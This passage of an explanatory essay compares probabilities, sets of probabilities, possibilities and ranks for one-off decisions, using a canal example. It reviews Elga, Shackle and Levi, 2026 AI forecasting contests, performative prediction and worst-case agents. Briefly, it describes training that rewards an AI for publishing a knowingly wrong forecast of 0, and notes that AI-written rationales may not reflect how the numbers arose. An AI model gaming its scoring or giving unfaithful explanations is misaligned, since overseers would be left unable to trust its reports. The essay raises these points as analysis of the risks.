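The person knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, and that her opinion about H won't change between them. She cares only about money, and each dollar matters equally to her. If she accepts both, she is certain to gain $5. Elga's main premise is that a rational person will accept at least one.

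Someone with an exact probability for H will always accept at least one of the two bets, because Bet A has a positive expected gain if that probability is below 60 percent and Bet B does if it is above 40 percent. For someone whose probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 percent, however, neither bet has a positive expected gain throughout the range. If she may reject any such bet, she may reject both.

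Elga then considers rules that would prevent this:

- She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45, which defeats the purpose of having a range.
- She could narrow her range to fit her first choice. But then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence.
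- She could plan to make her later choices fit her earlier ones, or judge the two choices as a sequence. But if she has rejected Bet A, accepting or rejecting Bet B has exactly the same consequences as it would if nobody had offered her Bet A. Since she cares only about those consequences, Elga holds that reason can't require different choices in the two cases.

Some of Elga's opponents accept that a rational person may reject both bets. Elga notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi openly accepted this. Elga finds it implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

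Another reply uses a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected gain. Let H be that the canal brings a large gain, which has an upper probability of 0.7 and a lower probability of 0. The planner can work out beforehand what she will do about Bet B:

| Decision on Bet A | Decision on Bet B | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 5 |
| Accept | Reject | −2.5 |
| Reject | Accept | −10 |
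| Reject | Reject | 0 |

She will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, because 5 is more than −2.5, and reject it otherwise. Her first decision is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not defeat this rule.

Elga's argument also does not work against the cautious rule for possibilities. Suppose that losing $10 has utility 0, no change has 0.5, a gain of $5 has 0.6 and a gain of $15 has 1. If the planner thinks ahead in the same way, accepting both bets scores 0.6 and rejecting both scores 0.5. Under the bold rule, she accepts Bet A even when she considers it alone. Elga's argument therefore works against someone who has a range of probabilities and no definite rule for choosing, but not against everyone who lacks exact probabilities.

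Elga points out that a person who ranks options by their lowest expected gain will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet pays the planner $15 if a fair coin lands heads and costs her $10 if it lands tails. Its expected gain is $2.50, so she wants it.

Now suppose that, before she decides, someone will tell her whether the coin and the canal "match", meaning that either the coin lands heads and the canal brings a large gain, or neither happens. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly if there will be a large gain, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 0.7. If they don't match, it ranges from 0.3 to 1. In both cases the lowest expected gain is negative, so she would refuse the bet. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to $2.50 not to be told. Paying to avoid information is strange for someone trying to make a good decision, and a person who maximises expected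 utility with an exact probability would never do it if the information were free.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the strategy of thinking ahead. Mahtani compares having an unsharp belief to glimpsing a large jar of sweets and having to say whether it holds at least 150. People will answer, but they might easily have answered the other way. Someone with an unsharp probability of rain would be just as unstable about many bets on rain, so she couldn't predict whether she would take Bet B.

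That is a good description of how people with vague beliefs often behave. It is a weaker objection to a planner who has adopted a rule and written down her grades, because she can predict her choice. But her grades then have to be exact, and a lower limit of 0.4 needs as much justification as a probability of 0.7 would.

### What Arrow, Shackle and Levi concluded

Arrow (1951), in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*, surveyed theories of choice under uncertainty. According to Zappia, he examined Shackle's theory there but was not persuaded by it. In passages Ellsberg quotes, Arrow says Knight's uncertainties have many of the properties of ordinary probabilities, and that people react to them much as they react to risks. If so, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes little difference to behaviour.

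The bets that Ellsberg later tried count against Arrow's claim about how people actually choose, because many people preferred known chances to unknown ones in a way that no probabilities fit. Ellsberg mentions that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought such people might need more practice in following the axioms, but this only defends a claim about how people should choose. The bets don't support Shackle's theory either, since his grades of potential surprise can't distinguish known odds from unknown ones.

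Shackle thought his critics were answering a different question from his. In 1955 he imagined two cricket captains who throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats first if the die shows a one, and England does otherwise. He held that the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we don't know, because "England, with probability 5/6" describes a long series of throws and the captains will throw only once.

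Ellsberg replies that most people would bet on England to bat first, and offer good odds. He also doubts that an Australian captain who wanted to bat first would be equally happy to toss a coin or to rely on throwing a one with a die. Shackle is right that nobody knows who will bat first, but a captain choosing between the coin and the die needs to know which gives him the better chance, and he can't learn that from grades of surprise.

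Levi (1984), in *Potential surprise*, argues that Shackle's ideas deserve serious attention from philosophers but are most interesting outside the domain Shackle intended. Levi distinguishes what a person takes for granted from her probability judgements about what remains open. She uses potential surprise to decide which new conclusions to take for granted, and probability to decide how to act. Levi didn't require these probabilities to be exact. This division fits the evidence so far quite well, since grades of disbelief represent plain beliefs better than probabilities do but are a poor guide to the decision about the canal.

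Accepting a conclusion can still change what the planner does. Suppose she accepts anything she believes to degree 0.7 or more. She believes to degree 0.8 that the fisheries won't collapse, so she takes this for granted when she decides. In the second version of the canal table, removing the collapse and rescaling the other probabilities raises the expected utility of digging from −5 to 25/0.85, or about 29. She now digs instead of waiting, although she has no new evidence about the fish. She therefore has to consider how much she would lose if she were wrong before she accepts that there will be no collapse, and her grade of surprise doesn't measure that loss.

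## An AI that must choose once

Suppose the government lets an AI system decide about the canal instead of a human planner. A follower of Shackle could argue that it should use possibilities or ranks rather than precise probabilities:

1. A capable AI may face decisions that nobody can repeat and that change the circumstances in which it makes them.
2. It won't have well-founded precise probabilities for the results.
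3. Coarser grades of possibility or disbelief would be better founded.
4. An AI that chose by such grades would do no worse than one that chose by probabilities.

### Crucial decisions for an AI

At present, companies mostly use AI forecasts for decisions they can repeat. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting startup Mantic mentions customers who trade on its forecasts, and trades are easy to group into a series. But Mantic has also worked for the British government, and governments make crucial decisions. An AI that people trusted to plan large projects would probably face some too.

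An AI may plausibly face crucial decisions even if many copies of it work at once, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, which makes pooling their decisions less effective. Suppose 100 copies each make a decision with the same average payoff and spread as the canal. If the payoffs are independent, the chance of a total above zero is about 88 percent, as it was for the planner's hundred decisions. If shared mistakes give each pair of payoffs a correlation of 0.2, the spread of the total rises from about 860 to about 3,900, and the chance falls to roughly 60 percent.

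### What an AI could know in advance

The argument that AI will lack good probabilities comes mainly from research on entrepreneurs. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, divide Knightian uncertainty into four problems, which we can illustrate with the canal:

- **Actor ignorance:** the AI doesn't know everything relevant about the two seas.
- **Practical indeterminism:** even with good information, it can't work out how the mixed water will develop.
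- **Agentic novelty:** people will invent new uses for the canal.
- **Competitive recursion:** rival ports will respond to the canal, and then to one another's responses.

They argue that AI's advantage in prediction depends on how well it handles these problems. They also identify areas of "computational irreducibility", where the only way to learn what a process will do is to let it run.

Irreducibility rules out exact prediction, but people use probabilities because they can't predict exactly. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next month, but people can estimate the chance from records of how often it rains at that time of year. Irreducibility also makes grades of possibility harder to justify, because an AI that can't work out what the mixed water will do will also struggle to rule outcomes out.

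Derbyshire draws on Townsend and colleagues to stress how people respond to an intervention. When the United States and Israel intervened in Iran in 2026, he writes, they may not have considered that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. If so, they made a serious mistake, but the mistake doesn't show that probabilities were unavailable. Iran had threatened to close the strait before, so a forecaster could have listed this response and estimated its probability.

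Felin and Holweg (2024) argue more broadly that AI's reliance on probability makes it largely backward-looking and imitative, while people can form theories and run experiments that produce new data. In their example, the record before anyone had achieved heavier-than-air flight consisted of failures, but someone with a theory of lift had a reason to keep trying. This is a good objection to forecasting from past frequencies alone, but it is less convincing about current AI. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a writer who works with the forecasting company Preseen recalls doubting that language models could produce new insights until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

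Other responses have been more hopeful. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, reply directly to Townsend and colleagues. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, suggest that AI can help people scan for developments, think of new options and model scenarios. They describe ways AI could help but don't measure how well it does, so forecasting results are better evidence.

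### The forecasting record

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, it had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. There is no long record of such outbreaks from which to calculate a frequency.

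Forecasters have to answer many questions before we can tell who forecasts well. Inc. Russia reports that Mantic's system, the runner-up, gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average participant gave him about 30 percent. He won, so Mantic's squared penalty was 0.36 and the average participant's was 0.49. If he had lost, the penalties would have been 0.16 and 0.09, and Mantic would have done worse.

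Telling the Future calls wins like this one "exhibition results". A stricter test compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on identical questions, with the professionals' answers hidden from the bots. Metaculus ran it on 99 questions in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

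| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots gave the correct answer a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did, while −1.25 means about 1 percent lower. The gaps in 2026 are too small to distinguish from chance, but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

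The Forecasting Research Institute also reported in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with top human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. But the institute last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models. The Metaculus comparison is therefore the better evidence.

These results refute the claim that nobody can give useful probabilities for unique events. However, the contest questions are mostly about the next few months, when most things stay much as they are. Metaculus instructs its test bots to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for forecasting how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter, but it is less suited to forecasting the effects of digging a canal, which destroys the status quo.

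Long-range forecasts are also much harder to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger asks a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system gives a 7 percent chance because several things would have to go right, including the biology, the funding and people's willingness to use the treatments. The reasoning is clear, but nobody can score the forecast for years.

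AI progress has been hard to forecast even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Outcomes with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, and errors about AI may share one cause. Even so, an AI deciding about something new shouldn't assume that its good record elsewhere will carry over.

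### From forecasts to causes

To decide about the canal, the AI needs to know what digging would cause, which is different from what usually happens when people dig. Suppose collapse follows digging in 4 percent of cases with good surveys and 20 percent of cases with bad ones. Suppose also that governments usually dig only after a good survey, so that 90 percent of past canals had one. Collapse then followed in 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percent of past cases. But if the AI digs whatever the survey finds, and half of all surveys are good, collapse follows in 12 percent of cases.

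*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. One possible remedy is to combine many conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as the survey result, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but not for an AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

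The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This would be a fair test of a crucial decision because the researchers, unlike the canal planner, can see what would have happened otherwise. But we couldn't judge from an AI's success in the game how much it understands about real fisheries.

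### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A published forecast can change what it describes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this "performative prediction" and worked out some of its mathematics. Suppose fishing crews who hear that the fisheries may collapse fish harder while they can. If the AI publishes a probability p of collapse, the actual probability becomes

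0.10 + 0.5p

If the AI publishes a forecast of 0.10, the actual probability becomes 0.15. If it then publishes 0.15, the actual probability becomes 0.175. Repeated corrections approach 0.20, the only forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, and they prove that repeated retraining reaches one under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't change too much in response to the forecast.

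Sometimes no forecast is stable, so any number the AI publishes will be wrong. Suppose instead that the government bans fishing whenever the forecast is at least 0.20, and that collapse has a probability of 0.05 with the ban and 0.30 without it. Any forecast of 0.20 or more is too high because it triggers the ban, and any lower forecast is too low because fishing continues.

Rewarding accuracy can also favour an incorrect forecast. In the example with the fishing crews, the expected squared penalty for a forecast of p is 0.10 + 0.3p. The correct forecast of 0.20 has an expected penalty of 0.16, but a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.10, because the crews then fish less and the outcome is easier to predict. Training that only minimised this penalty would teach the AI to publish 0, although the true probability would then be 10 percent.

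Forecasters in a Metaculus contest have almost no influence on the outcomes, so their success doesn't show that they could handle these problems. The AI also can't dig the canal several times to find a stable forecast. It has to predict everyone's reactions in advance, which is Derbyshire's point about interventions.

Possibilities and ranks have the same problem. If the AI announced that a collapse would be very surprising, the crews would react to that too. So an AI may well lack good probabilities for a crucial decision, but most of the reasons for this are also reasons to distrust its possibilities and ranks.

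### Whether coarser grades are better founded

"The probability of collapse is at most 0.2" claims less than "the probability of collapse is 0.10", so the evidence must support it at least as well. This is an argument for using possibilities if the AI treats them as upper probabilities. But it applies equally to any set of probabilities, and possibilities can describe only some of those sets. They can't express known even odds, for example. The argument doesn't support ranks, because ranks don't set limits on probability.

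The main differences between the measures are these:

| | Precise probabilities | Sets of probabilities | Possibilities | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | Good, given a starting probability | Good, unless the set starts too wide | Good, given a statistical model | Poor with frequencies |
| Unlisted outcomes | Need a reserve | Reserve can be a range | No fixed reserve, but weaker beliefs | Same as possibilities |
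| Larger stakes | Counted | Counted | Counted only if grades limit probability | Counted only as orders of magnitude |
| Computation | Can be heavy | Usually heavier | Light for rules | Light for rules |
| What an overseer can check | Accuracy over many forecasts | Whether ranges were too narrow | Whether upper limits were too low | What the AI believes, but not its accuracy |

Researchers have had some success with possibilities when they have plenty of data. The neural network of Ni and colleagues can indicate when it has little basis for an answer. Ismaïl Baaj and Pierre Marquis presented another system, Π-NeSy, in 2025. Its neural network reads handwritten digits and gives each possible reading a probability. The system converts these probabilities into possibilities and applies rules to them, for example to add handwritten numbers or to check whether a grid of digits is a correct Sudoku.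 Baaj and Marquis report that it does well against other systems that combine networks with rules.

We can't learn much about the canal from such tasks, because the network can train on thousands of labelled digits. The same trouble with many small risks also arises in them. If the network reads each of the 81 digits in a full Sudoku with 99 percent confidence, the possibilistic certainty that it has read them all correctly is also 0.99, but the probability is only about 44 percent if its errors are independent.

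Unlisted outcomes are a problem for an AI whichever measure it uses. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) argues that, where new things keep emerging, nobody can fit every relevant concept into a complete list of states, so people must sometimes replace their theories. An AI may be good at extending its list, since Hürriyet Daily News reports that the most advanced forecasting models already generate their own questions about the future. But it would still need a catch-all for the outcomes it hasn't listed.

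### Computing and checking the grades

Possibilities have an advantage over probabilities in computing with explicit rules. Dubois and Prade explain that a conclusion is certain to degree 0.6 exactly when it follows, by ordinary logic, from the premises that are certain to at least 0.6. If the AI's rules have 15 grades of certainty, it can find how certain a conclusion is in four tests, by testing the middle grade first, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Computing an exact probability can take much more work, because 30 yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations.

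This matters less for today's best AI forecasting systems, since they don't work through every combination. FutureSearch's system produced its 7 percent in about five minutes. Rienstra and others have shown that ranks are convenient for programs that diagnose faults, but speed is rarely the main concern when deciding whether to join two seas.

The rules also help an overseer see why the AI reached a conclusion. If the AI is certain to degree 0.6 that the fisheries will suffer, some premise in the best proof has grade 0.6, so the overseer knows to check that premise first. Dubois and Prade describe extensions that record which sources support each claim, or the reasons for it. The overseer could then see when a conclusion depends entirely on one biologist.

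Probabilities can come with reasons too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts by AIs from three companies alongside experts' forecasts, with the AIs' written explanations. These explanations are easy to read but might not describe what produced the numbers. In a rule-based system, the overseer can trace the calculation.

Overseers can also misread a number. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* contrasts people who report how likely they think an unprecedented event is with people who expect a speaker to allow for Knightian uncertainty first. A reader of the second kind might take "collapse: 10 percent" as a much stronger claim than the AI's evidence supports. A range would make the lack of evidence clearer, as would a pair of possibility and necessity values if the reader knows what they mean.

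Possibilities are harder than probabilities to check against results. If an AI gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 20 percent and only 5 happen, its forecasts were too high. If it instead gives each an upper probability of 20 percent, 5 events would be consistent with that, while 35 would be strong evidence that the limits were too low. As with Martin's error guarantees, the overseer must also check that the grades are informative. Ranks are even harder to check, because a rank of 2 doesn't imply any particular frequency.

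### Choosing by the worst plausible model

The cautious and bold rules for possibilities can ignore free improvements and increases in the worst loss, so an AI that used them could do worse than one that used probabilities. It could instead treat the grades as upper probabilities and rank each option by its lowest expected utility. With the canal's original grades, a collapse has a probability of at most 0.2 and harm of any kind at most 0.6. The lowest expected utility of digging is therefore

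0.2 × (−200) + 0.4 × (−40) + 0.4 × 20 = −48

so the AI waits. If a collapse cost 2,000 instead of 200, the result would be −408, so this rule does respond to larger stakes. It can also still discount a remote disaster that has a low possibility. But it is very cautious. The highest expected utility that the same grades allow is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

*Knightian uncertainty*, a paper on regulation, describes the temptation to avoid the worst case altogether when nobody can assign probabilities, and names AI as one area where the question might arise. In two proposals from AI research, the AI considers the worst case only among models of the world that it takes seriously.

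One is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian needs a hypothesis that describes the whole world, but an AI can't model the world completely, because the world is too complicated and contains the AI itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the world, such as how salty the water will become, and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability functions, and the AI chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected utility.

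A planner who reasons from the worst case may pay to avoid free information, as we saw with the fair coin that might "match" the canal. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by changing how she learns. Let q be the probability of a large gain, which can be anything from 0 to 0.7. The bet pays 15 for heads and costs 10 for tails. Before she hears anything, the two possible messages contribute these amounts to her expected gain if she plans to take the bet:

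- "Match" contributes 0.5q × 15 − 0.5(1 − q) × 10 = 12.5q − 5.
- "No match" contributes 0.5(1 − q) × 15 − 0.5q × 10 = 7.5 − 12.5q.

These two amounts always add up to 2.5. If she hears "match" and considers only the first amount, the worst case is −5, so she refuses the bet. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, she still counts the second amount, although "no match" can no longer happen. Taking the bet then has a worst case of 2.5. Refusing it gives 7.5 − 12.5q, which is −1.25 at worst, so she takes the bet as she had planned.

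This makes her choices consistent over time, and she has no reason to avoid the information. But her decision must depend on what she would have gained in a situation she knows didn't occur, which many people will find strange. A hypothesis that leaves too much open also brings back the problem with unlisted disasters, because the worst case may be equally bad for every option.

The other proposal is the pessimistic agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described in 2020. It gives probabilities to many models of the world, keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a chosen level, and acts on the worst of those. Suppose the AI has three models of the canal:

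| Model | Probability of the model | Expected utility of digging |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the table | 0.6 | +10 |
| Second version | 0.3 | −5 |
| A severe model | 0.1 | −100 |

If the level is 0.5, the AI keeps only the first model and digs. If the level is 0.8, it also keeps the second and waits. An ordinary Bayesian averages all three models and gets 6 − 1.5 − 10 = −5.5, so she waits. With a low level, the "pessimistic" AI can be less cautious than the Bayesian because it drops the severe model.

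Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause the kind of unprecedented event its designers worry about, even if the designers can't specify the event exactly. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less. Both results are for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and they rely on assumptions about the models it starts with. For the canal, a guarantee against unprecedented events might mean that the AI never digs. The government may want that from an AI, but someone else would still have to decide whether to dig.

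### Combining probabilities and possibilities

An AI could use probabilities where it has data and possibilities where it has only expert opinion. Suppose records from other waters show that predators will cross with probability 0.3. Nobody has data on what happens next, but experts give a collapse possibility 0.5 if predators cross and 0.1 if they don't. If these grades are upper probabilities, the upper probability of a collapse is

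0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

The AI could instead convert the probabilities into possibilities, assigning 0.3 to crossing and 1 to no crossing. Under the product rule, a collapse has possibility max(0.3 × 0.5, 1 × 0.1) = 0.15, which is too low to be an upper limit. If the AI takes the smaller number in each pair instead of multiplying, it gets 0.3, which is a valid upper limit here but higher than necessary. If the experts' grades are only ordinal, the AI can't multiply them by a probability.

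Even when the calculation is sound, the result may no longer be a possibility measure. Suppose that if predators cross, the experts give harm a possibility of 1 and no harm 0.5, and if predators don't cross, they give harm 0.2 and no harm 1. Averaging with the same probabilities gives harm 0.44 and no harm 0.85, but possibility theory requires at least one outcome to have a possibility of 1. The AI therefore needs something more general to represent the result, such as Shafer's belief functions or a set of probabilities.

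Spohn's way of combining ranks with probabilities, which gives each rank its own probability function, has a different problem. In the planner's original ranks, only the small gain has rank 0. An AI that calculated expected utilities from the rank-0 probabilities would value digging at 20 and ignore the collapse until something surprised it, which would be too late for an irreversible decision.

If a collapse has a utility of −200 and any other result of digging has a utility of 20, an upper probability of collapse of 0.22 and a lower probability of 0 give digging an expected utility between −28.4 and 20. Waiting has a utility of 0, so the data and the experts' grades together don't determine which option is better. The AI could apply a worst-case rule, or it could act only when one option is better throughout the range and otherwise ask the planner. Asking is reasonable for the canal, because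 she can still dig next year. It would be less safe in an epidemic, where cases keep rising while the AI waits for an answer.
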